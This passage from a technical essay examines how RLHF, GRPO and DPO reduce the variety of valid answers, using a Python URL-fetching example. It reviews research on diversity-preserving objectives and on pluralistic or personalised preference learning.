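Suppose λ is 0.1, and people slightly prefer `urllib.request` (*s* = 0.9) to Requests (*s* = 0.7). The rewards are 1.09 and 1.07. In a group with the two broken programs, GRPO gives the working programs advantages of +1.02 and +0.98 and the broken ones about −1, which is the desired result.

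When every program works, dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates a slight preference. In a group with two copies of each valid solution, the average reward is 1.08 and the standard deviation is only 0.01. The division gives `urllib.request` an advantage of +1 and Requests −1, so training pushes the Requests program down as hard as it pushed down the broken code. A smaller λ doesn't help, because the standard deviation shrinks with it. Without the division, the advantages would be +0.01 and −0.01, and training would push the Requests program down only slightly.

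## What happens to valid answers that were not preferred

A valid answer can almost disappear from a model's output even if 40% of users prefer it. A short derivation shows that this follows from the RLHF objective itself.

### From a slight majority to near certainty

For any one question, the reward and the drift penalty, weighted by β, fit under one logarithm, since *r* equals β log e^(r/β):

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

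Now define a distribution π* by multiplying each reference probability by e^(r/β) and dividing by *Z*, the sum of these products over all answers:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

With this definition, the objective equals β log *Z* − β KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change *Z*, and the KL divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so the best possible model is π*.

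Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model writes each answer half the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The trained model's odds of writing A are then 1.5^(1/β) to 1. At β = 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so it writes A 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, they are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so it writes A 98.3% of the time.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1. The table shows A's share of the ideal model's output across that range.

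| Users who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

Training usually stops before it reaches this solution, which reduces the effect. But Xiao, Li and colleagues point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) that stopping early can't remove the bias, because the model is still moving towards a skewed target.

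Researchers disagree about what causes the collapse. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the drift penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to the goal of maximising average reward, and argues that the penalty counteracts collapse. The second explanation is better because, as Xiao and colleagues show, a 51% majority is enough for the ideal model to give only the majority's answer when there is no penalty. At the usual values of β, the penalty is too weak to keep both answers in use.

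### Why equal rewards don't bring back a rare answer

The formula also gives the odds between any two answers:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\;e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}.$$

As with a perfectly learned tie, two answers with equal rewards keep their reference proportions, because the last factor is 1. For example, a reference model might use `urllib.request` in 49% of its programs and Requests in 1%, with the other 50% broken. A perfect test suite gives both working programs the same reward. In the ideal solution with a small β, the broken code almost vanishes and the output is about 98% `urllib.request` and 2% Requests, so Requests is still rare even though its share has doubled.

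A rare answer can stay rare even if most users prefer it. If 60% prefer A but the reference model writes it only 10% of the time, then at β = 1 the trained model writes it 14% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse", in which the reference model gives one answer almost no probability and people's preference for it has almost no effect on the trained model.

They looked for this in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated two responses to each prompt and compared the reference model's probabilities for them. One response was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. The researchers suspect that length is the cause, since each extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below one. If that number averages 0.8, an answer that is 20 tokens longer is about 87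 times less probable.

For questions with several solutions, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experiment compares exact texts and a model can write the same solution in thousands of ways. A particular long answer that uses Requests may have a tiny probability even if the model often gives answers that use Requests.

Human taste may add to the problem. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), the 2025 work that introduced the Verbalized Sampling method found that annotators tend to favour text to which a base model assigns higher probability, even between responses matched on correctness. A reward model that learns their preferences perfectly therefore also learns this bias towards familiar text.

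A small bias in the reward toward answers the reference model already favors can have a large effect. Suppose the reward includes 0.1 times the logarithm of an answer's reference probability. At β = 0.1, the ideal model's odds between two equally good answers are the square of the reference model's odds. If the reference model splits them 90% to 10%, the ideal model splits them 98.8% to 1.2%.

### How similar the answers are

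In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured variety in the answers of more than 70 models. They chose 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and had each model answer each one 50 times. They converted the answers to embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and compared them on a scale where 1 is the closest match.

In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers was nearly as high, between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

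Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human judgements on each of many pairs of answers. Reward models and LLM judges matched human ratings less well where people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. Developers most need a reward model to avoid arbitrarily favouring one answer in these cases.

The similarity scores are hard to interpret, however. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which were only 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In the original data, they found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas also scored above 0.8, depending on how they separated the ideas.

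Some excess similarity remains. In a test with min-p, a token-sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of Jiang and colleagues' pairs had similarity scores above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. But nobody has collected a matching set of human answers, so we can't tell whether the models are less varied than people are.

The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues' chart of the answers seemed to show two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the original answers by what they compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%. The river dominated, but dozens of other comparisons still appeared. People have compared time to a river for thousands of years, so the models may simply have learned the comparison from people.

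Embeddings would be a poor way to count distinct programming solutions. Two short programs that fetch the same page with different libraries share a purpose and most of their words, so their embeddings could be almost identical. *DivAlgo* instead measures differences between algorithms.

*DivAlgo* (2026) covers 24 code models and uses the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a collection effectively contains. The most varied single model scored 4.84 when it answered the same prompt repeatedly. Pooling programs from all 24 models raised the score only to 6.69. Pooling should have raised it far more if each model had favoured different algorithms, so the models seem to favour many of the same ones.

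None of these studies compares a model before and after preference training, so they can't show how much of the similarity comes from that training. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that fine-tuned models can be more varied than the data they learn from, depending on the model and the data set.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a controlled experiment on pass-or-fail rewards using bigram models, which choose each token based only on the previous one. Training started from eight random versions of the model, and in every run the share of valid outputs approached 100% while variety fell towards zero. In theory, valid outputs should have kept their reference proportions, but a model this simple can't represent that solution. The bigram model that came closest to the target distribution,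 by one measure, produced valid outputs only 43% of the time. Large language models are far more flexible, so the result shows a risk for limited models but can't be used to predict how current ones will behave.

### Splitting the drift penalty

Slocum and colleagues start from the fact that the KL penalty has two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-H(\pi).$$

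The cross-entropy *H*(π, π_ref) is high when the model writes answers that the reference finds improbable. The entropy *H*(π) is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. Standard RLHF gives both parts the weight β. Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, keeps β for the cross-entropy and gives the entropy its own weight α. The ideal solution becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

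Raising α weakens the effect of small reward gaps. It also shrinks imbalances inherited from the reference model, so it can make a rare valid answer more likely.

Xiao and colleagues' method, preference matching, removes the reference model and maximises reward plus entropy. Each answer's share of the output is then proportional to e^r, where r is its reward, so if users split 60–40 between two answers, the model gives those answers in the same proportion. The table shows how often each method's ideal solution gives B, the valid answer that 40% of users prefer.

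| Method | Reference writes B 50% of the time | Reference writes B 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF, β = 0.1 | 1.7% | 0.04% |
| Split penalty, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 11.6% | 1.8% |
| Split penalty, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 40% | 31% |
| Preference matching | 40% | 40% |

The methods that raise the probability of B the most also raise the probability of nonsense the most. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a string that is a million times less probable than a good answer under the reference model ends up only about four times less probable, if the reward model scores them equally. Reward models are trained on sensible text, so they may well misjudge nonsense strings, which vastly outnumber good answers.

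Xiao and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied pure preference matching to OPT-1.3B. The model's perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probabilities to the tokens it writes, rose from about 7 to 2,344, and the text no longer read naturally. They then limited the method to answers that are reasonably probable under the reference model, and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest.

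The limited version worked better. The gap between the model's preferences and the reward model's, measured as a KL divergence, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. The drawbacks on Llama were that perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64 and answers grew from 108 to 254 tokens.

Matching preferences didn't clearly increase variety. Entropy on Llama fell from 1.05 to 0.79, but these values are so low that they must be averages per token. Because the answers also became much longer, the variety of whole answers could have risen or fallen.

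Slocum and colleagues used Mistral-7B to compare the split penalty with DPO at higher temperatures, which make each token choice more random. Raising the temperature is a crude way to add variety because one bad token can ruin everything after it. At a temperature of 1.4, the DPO model produced strings of non-words. The split penalty gave a better balance of quality and variety on all nine combinations of measures. The quality of its output still fell as α rose, although the text stayed mostly readable.

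Another test used school and competition mathematics, with 128 attempts at each problem. Ordinary DPO was best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest school problems, the split penalty beat DPO by 10% after 128 attempts and matched DPO's 128-attempt result after only 84. With a single attempt, the models that gave more varied answers did worse.

*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) instead maximises entropy while requiring answers to meet a minimum quality. This suits programs with tests, where a developer could require every answer to pass and then maximise variety.

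### Choosing unusual winners

A developer can also leave the objective alone and change the preference pairs. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, build each pair in four steps:

1. The model writes many answers to a prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The procedure collects the answers with rewards near the top in one group and those near the bottom in another.
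4. The most unusual answer in the top group becomes the winner, and the most typical answer in the bottom group becomes the loser. Training then uses the ordinary DPO loss.

In the first experiment, the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B to invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. Before training, more than 10% of them were named Astrid. The researchers generated 10,000 people from each model and counted unique values as a share of the valid outputs. The average share was 8.5% with DPO on freshly generated answers and 54.1% with the new pairs, which also had a slightly better quality score. The paper's claim of "45.6% more diverse" attributes is the difference between these two shares in percentage points.

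Quality did fall in creative writing. When models listed five words for a story with a given title, one setting produced 74.6% more variety than DPO, but its average reward was 6.4% lower. For one-paragraph stories, the most varied setting raised the number of unique words from 708 to 921 and lowered the reward from 0.164 to 0.153.

Lanchantin and colleagues didn't try the method on code, but it would be easy to adapt by using tests to form the groups. A Requests program that passes could then be preferred to the old `urllib` code and become more probable because it is rare. Without tests, the method is riskier, since a program can be rare because it has an error that the reward model didn't detect.

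The experiment with invented people also shows how the method can penalise valid answers. All valid outputs had the same reward, so the researchers chose both winners and losers from the valid group, preferring rare names to common ones. Applied to programs, the same method would penalise `urllib.request` simply for being the usual choice.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a correction that doesn't treat valid answers as losers. It divides each outcome's reward by the probability that the model currently gives that outcome, so rare successes count for more. Ideally, the model then produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards, and two working solutions with a reward of 1 become equally common. Someone still has to decide which programs count as the same solution, because the method would reward trivial differences if every change of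 variable name created a new outcome.

### Asking for several answers at once

Users and developers who can't retrain a model can ask it for more than one answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) shows why repeating the same request is often useless. When prompts asked for each of several options to be equally likely, more than 94% of separate calls returned the same option. On some prompts, the top option led by more than 14 units on a natural-log scale, which is odds of over a million to one. Doubling the temperature would halve a lead of 14 to 7, which is still odds of about 1,100 to one.

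Yet the same models could describe the even spread correctly. Verbalized Sampling uses this ability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that the model is prompted to give several answers with a probability for each, and a separate program then draws one at random using those probabilities. For the URL question, a model might list `urllib.request` at 55%, Requests at 40% and httplib2 at 5%. The method makes the output longer, and the stated probabilities may not match how often programmers use each library.

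*DivAlgo* provides the best evidence that asking a model for varied solutions works on code. Repeatedly asking one model, Gemma 4 31B, for different solutions produced a Vendi score (a measure of diversity) of 8.83, compared with 6.69 from pooling the solutions of 24 models. So a model can produce many algorithms that it almost never uses by default.

Vaguer requests for originality add less variety. Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 models to write as a poet known for startling images. The answers were much more spread out by the study's embedding measures, and the most common idea appeared less often. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. For code, a prompt that specifies the desired difference, such as "use only the standard library", should be more dependable than one that asks for creativity.

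### When one answer is enough

Someone who asks how to fetch a URL usually wants one program that works. If 60% of users prefer A, the rest prefer B, and the model knows nothing else about them, always giving A satisfies 60%. Giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time would satisfy only 52%, because 60% of the people who want A would get A and 40% of those who want B would get B. The case for always giving A is even stronger if A is also more reliable, or if colleagues will have to maintain the code.

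Some disagreement in the data is also error. Slocum and colleagues note that people disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one data set, and that much of this is probably noise. When disagreement is noise, favouring the majority cancels out individual mistakes.

Variety is useful when a model gets several attempts and a test can identify the one that worked. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem for which 60% of preferred solutions use one technique and 40% use another, but only the second succeeds. A model that keeps the 60–40 split has a 99% chance of trying the second technique within ten attempts, compared with 16% for a model that has sharpened the split to 98.3–1.7.

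Variety among valid answers also matters when several programs do the same job as a safeguard, which is the subject of *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026). If three programs each fail on 10% of inputs and their failures are independent, a majority vote fails on 2.8%. If all three fail on the same inputs, the vote still fails on 10%, so the extra programs don't improve reliability.

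When a model with millions of users always gives the most likely answer, a flaw in the library it favours affects far more projects. The generated code may also later become training data in which the alternatives are even rarer. But varying answers at random doesn't help when the right answer depends on the user. Someone running Python 2, for example, needs the old `urllib` code in every reply, not just 40% of them.

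## Keeping different users' preferences apart

A model can give a Python 2 user the old `urllib` code and a Python 3 user newer code only if it can tell them apart. Preference training usually discards this information, because developers pool comparisons from many people, leave out who made each one, and fit a single reward to the result. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's judgement but isn't given to the reward model. Examples include a user's Python version and a preference for short answers.

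### Why people disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined how often annotators disagree about which of two chatbot replies is better. It used two data sets, MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs of replies with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting disagreements where everyone had at most a slight preference.

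They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. One pair can have several causes. The table leaves out four categories that concern refusals.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
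| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |

The samples were small, so differences of a few points mean little. Most of the causes of split votes are compatible with both replies being valid, but errors are an exception, because some annotators probably missed a mistake or thought it less serious than others did. A split vote therefore doesn't prove that both replies are valid.

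### What one pooled reward learns

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with enough data, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their average win rate when hidden context causes people to disagree. They equate this ranking with the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point for each answer a voter ranks below it.

The proof that Halpern and colleagues give is short. When the loss is at its minimum, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate:

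$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{z}\sigma(r_y-r_z)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{z}P(y \text{ preferred to } z).$$

Here *n* is the number of answers, and an answer compared with itself counts as a tie. The left side increases with the score *r* of answer *y*, so an answer with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score.

Suppose 60% of users can install packages. They rank Requests (A) first, then `urllib.request` (B), then the lower-level `http.client` (C). The other 40% can only use B and C, which come with Python, so they rank B first, C second and A last.

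| Answer | Points from each of the 60% | Points from each of the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Requests | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B, `urllib.request` | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| C, `http.client` | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

B wins, although most users prefer A. The fitted scores put B ahead of A by 0.31, which predicts that 58% of users prefer B to A, but only 40% do. If the reference model writes A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the ideal trained model writes B about 21 times as often as A.

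The common practice of keeping only the majority's label for each pair can reverse this result. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so A comes first with majority labels. Halpern and colleagues point out that this practice replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win.

The Borda result also depends on C, which hardly anyone would choose. Without C, A beats B by 0.6 to 0.4. With a second copy of C, B's lead over A grows from 0.2 to 0.6. The 60% could exploit this by falsely ranking C above B. The averages would then be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, so their favourite, A, would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators may have a reason to misreport their preferences in this way.

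### When the compromise is reasonable

B is a sensible choice in this example if the model knows nothing about the user, because it works for everybody, while A is useless to the 40% who can't install it. Halpern and colleagues write that the Borda count favours answers that no group strongly objects to, though critics say it also favours bland ones.

The same rankings can arise from very different needs. Suppose everyone can run all three programs. The 60% rate A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0 for usefulness, and the 40% rate B, C and A at 10, 9 and 8 (invented numbers). The average usefulness is 9.2 for A and 4.6 for B, but B still wins the Borda count because the rankings haven't changed. Compared with A, the compromise B is much less useful to the 60% and only slightly more useful to the 40%.

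Users in the minority can also have the most at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts students who need the money.

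Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average usefulness from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't record how much better one answer is. The ranking learned from comparisons does match average usefulness if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. That describes careless clicking fairly well, but not a hidden Python version, which makes some answers worthless and leaves others unaffected. However, the researchers note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so ignoring the strength of preferences isn't always a fault.

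### A range of rewards for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should predict a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. In one version, the model gives a mean μ and a standard deviation *s*, and the chance that a user prefers A to B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose Requests has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while `urllib.request` has 1.4 and 0.3. The formula predicts that 53% of users prefer Requests. An ordinary reward model could predict the same near-tie, but it couldn't show that opinions vary much more about Requests. A cautious developer could score each answer by the level that 99% of its distribution exceeds. That gives Requests −2.0 and `urllib.request` 0.7, so the cautious choice is the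 program that hardly anyone dislikes.

The researchers tested the idea on Anthropic's conversation data, in which half the labels favor helpfulness and half favor harmlessness. They didn't tell the model which labels were which, and they measured how much of the variation in reward the text could explain. The share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the mixture, which showed that the method could detect missing information.

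Another test used prompts that people had written to trick chatbots into harmful replies. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time. A distributional model with cautious scoring did so 13.4% of the time, though its accuracy on helpfulness was 2 points lower. Without cautious scoring, the same distributional model scored the harmful reply higher 32.1% of the time, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring.

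Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could identify the pairs on which people disagree. They measured how often a model ranks a disputed pair as more disputed than an agreed one, so guessing scores 0.5. The ordinary reward models they trained scored 0.44 to 0.49, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. A small gap in reward was therefore not a sign of disagreement. Their own distributional models scored 0.58 to 0.65, which is better but still weak.

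A wide distribution warns a developer that users disagree about an answer. It doesn't identify the users who want it.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, sort users into groups and then train one model for all of them:

1. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.
2. The procedure assigns every user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices.
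3. It retrains each reward model on the users assigned to it, and repeats the assignment until the groups settle.
4. It finds the group whose average reward from the language model is lowest, trains the language model to raise that reward, and checks again which group is worst off.

The larger experiments used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes, and varied the relative size of the groups. The table shows how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices, and how often the resulting language model beat the untrained one.

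| Training | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, groups 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward, groups 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward, groups 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | | | 57.5% | 60.0% |

At 10:1 the single reward model was worse than guessing for the minority, presumably because it had learned the majority's opposite taste. MaxMin-RLHF gave the minority its best win rate in all three pairs of groups tested. However, each win rate comes from only 50 prompts, so it is uncertain by about 14 points either way. Chakraborty and colleagues also describe the data for the grouping step as evenly split, so the fairest comparison may be with the 1:1 row, where the minority gains 8 points instead of 15.

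Suppose the Borda points are the rewards in the Requests example. The method would then aim to write A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time, which gives both groups an average of 4/3. It would aim for the same mixture if the people who can't install packages were 1% of users instead of 40%. Those people would still get a program they can't run in one reply out of three.

Comparing groups is also difficult because Bradley-Terry data determine only differences between rewards. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but it could change which group appears worst off. A developer has to put the groups' rewards on a common scale before identifying the worst-off group.

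### Modelling the strength of a preference

In DPO, β controls how sharply the predicted preference responds to a gap between two answers, and it is the same for every pair. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, treat β as a random quantity and learn its distribution along with the model. The loss for a pair becomes

$$L=-\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big],$$

where Δ is the winner's log-ratio to the reference model minus the loser's. Suppose β is 0.02 half the time and 0.18 half the time, an average of 0.1. At the start of training, when Δ is 0, a pair pushes the model exactly as hard as in DPO with β at 0.1. If the model has come to favour the loser strongly, with Δ at −20, the pair pushes only a quarter as hard.

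This protects a valid answer from a few stray labels, but it could also weaken the influence of a consistent minority, whose choices would keep contradicting the model. Because β is always positive, the distribution can represent people who care more or less about the same preference, but not people who want opposite answers.

Imai and colleagues report a gain of 11.2 points in overall performance on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. On PRISM, a data set that includes the age, education and employment of more than 1,500 annotators, they also measured how much more probable the model made the preferred reply than the rejected one. This margin was larger than with DPO when averaged over demographic groups, and about the same when averaged over all comparisons. But a margin can grow on pairs the model already ranks correctly, so a larger average doesn't guarantee that the model ranks more of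 a group's pairs correctly. The method needs no group labels for training, which is useful because many data sets have none.

### Ranking answers for one asker

ALMupQA's weighted sum ranks the answers to a question the same way for every user. In *SE-PQA*, Kasela, Pasi and colleagues (2023) tried to predict which answer a particular asker would accept. They used about a million questions from 50 Stack Exchange communities, excluding Stack Overflow, on subjects such as cooking, law and travel.

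Their system first selects 100 candidates by keyword, from a pool of about 2 million answers. It then ranks the candidates by a weighted sum of the keyword score, a language model's score and a personal score:

$$s=\frac{|T_{\text{answerer}}\cap T_{\text{asker}}|}{|T_{\text{asker}}|+1}.$$

One *T* is the set of topic tags the asker has put on questions, and the other is the set of tags on questions the answerer has answered. If an asker has used four tags and the answerer has answered questions under three of them, the score is 3/5.

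Adding the personal score raised the share of questions where the accepted answer ranked first from 40.3% to 42.6% with one language model, and from 41.7% to 44.0% with another. Each gain amounts to roughly 450 more of the 19,811 test questions.

Some of this gain may have little to do with personal taste. The asker's tags include those on the current question, so the score also helps the system find people who know the topic. The results within single communities, where topics vary less, fit this explanation. The average gain there fell from 2 points to 1.1. The best weight for the personal score was zero in 25 of the 50 communities, and only 12 showed a statistically significant improvement.

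### Why answers and users both have to vary

People can only reveal a preference between answers they see. If both candidates use `urllib.request`, a vote between them can't show that someone would prefer Requests. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment data set, illustrates with experiments that existing collection methods can't capture some preferences at all. The data set covers several languages and cultures, and its collection method is designed around this problem.

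When a model's answers vary little, random pairs rarely compare different solutions. If it writes `urllib.request` 98% of the time and Requests 2% of the time, only about 4% of randomly drawn pairs compare the two, so it takes many votes to learn about Requests. Asking the model for one program with each library reduces the number of votes needed. This is less of a problem with Stack Overflow, where different people wrote the answers and often chose different solutions.

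Variety in how users weigh the features of an answer also makes it possible to learn each feature separately. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) analyses a common design that describes each answer the same way for all users but lets them weigh its features differently. For a URL program, the features might be ease of use and whether it needs installation. If every user weighs these in the same proportions, their votes reveal only the combined total.

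Kang proves that if the users' weights cover every combination of features that could change somebody's best answer, a simple learner that always follows its current estimate keeps its total loss below a fixed limit, however long it runs. Otherwise, the loss of every learner in a broad class grows at least with the logarithm of the number of interactions. Logarithmic growth is slow, since going from a thousand interactions to a million only doubles the logarithm. The proof assumes that each user has one best answer, ahead of the others by a clear gap, so it doesn't cover someone who would be equally happy with two libraries.

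### Stating the condition, or asking

When a model doesn't know the user's situation, it can also say which answer fits which situation and let the user choose. For the URL question, it could recommend Requests to Python 3 users who can install packages, `urllib.request` to those who can't, and `urllib.urlopen` to anyone still on Python 2. Developers could train for this by adding the condition to the question in each preference pair. Requests would then be preferred when the user can install packages and rejected when they can't, so the labels would no longer contradict each other.

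*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) separates three aims: covering the range of views people hold, following a condition that the user states, and reproducing how common each view is. The last aim is a poor one for code that has to run on a particular machine. Suppose half of all users need Python 2 code and half need Python 3, and the model gives each group the right version only 20% of the time. Its output is still half Python 2 and half Python 3, exactly the proportions that users need overall.

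Listing conditions works best when there are few of them and each solution is short. The extra length will annoy some readers, since length was the most common cause of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' samples. If the code is long or depends on many details, the model can ask a question first, though this delays the answer.

Automatic grading discourages clarifying questions. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model grade replies to unclear requests, replies that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, while replies that asked what the user meant averaged 6.94. In a benchmark of real requests, they found six disputed cases in which a model had asked for clarification, and the model that asked lost five of them. Training on such grades would teach a model to guess or list options, even when one short question would establish what the user meant.

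### Objections to personalised answers

Most people leave too little data to learn from. In Kasela and colleagues' collection, the median user had written one post, and about 80% had written at most two. The personalised test used much more active users, who averaged 76 earlier posts, so its gains may not extend to typical users. Kang also cites 2025 work by Rezk and others in which ordinary methods often matched or beat personalised ones.

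The usual approach is to learn most of the model's parameters from everyone and only a few from each person. Developers can also choose carefully whom to ask. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with labels a language model predicts for each user, then replaces some with the user's own. The method favours comparisons where the prediction is probably wrong, users whose preferences the model represents badly, and any group the developer has marked as important. In one setting, two equally uncertain comparisons differ in value by a factor of 2.5 if one user's labels have a quality of 0.7 and the other's 0.9. Replacing 20% of the labels closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predictive quality between training on predicted labels and training on true ones. But the preferences in that training test were synthetic, so real people may be harder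 to predict.

A profile can also be wrong about the present question. The same programmer might maintain a Python 2 system at work and write Python 3 at home, so a history of Python 2 questions would lead to the wrong code for the home project. Inferring needs from someone's group is even riskier because, as Wu and Bodhwani stress, members of a group can differ widely. The remedy is to use facts about the task before facts about the person. A coding assistant can read the project's Python version from its files, and a chatbot can ask. When neither is possible, explaining when each answer applies is safer than guessing.

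Personalisation could also mean telling people only what they like. A user who always accepts the quickest fix might get more code that turns off certificate checks. The Community Alignment paper states that it does not recommend steering a model towards every preference, and it cites earlier work on personalisation within bounds. For code, some of those bounds can be tests that every program must pass, whoever asks for it. Political and moral questions have no such tests, so somebody has to decide where the bounds lie.
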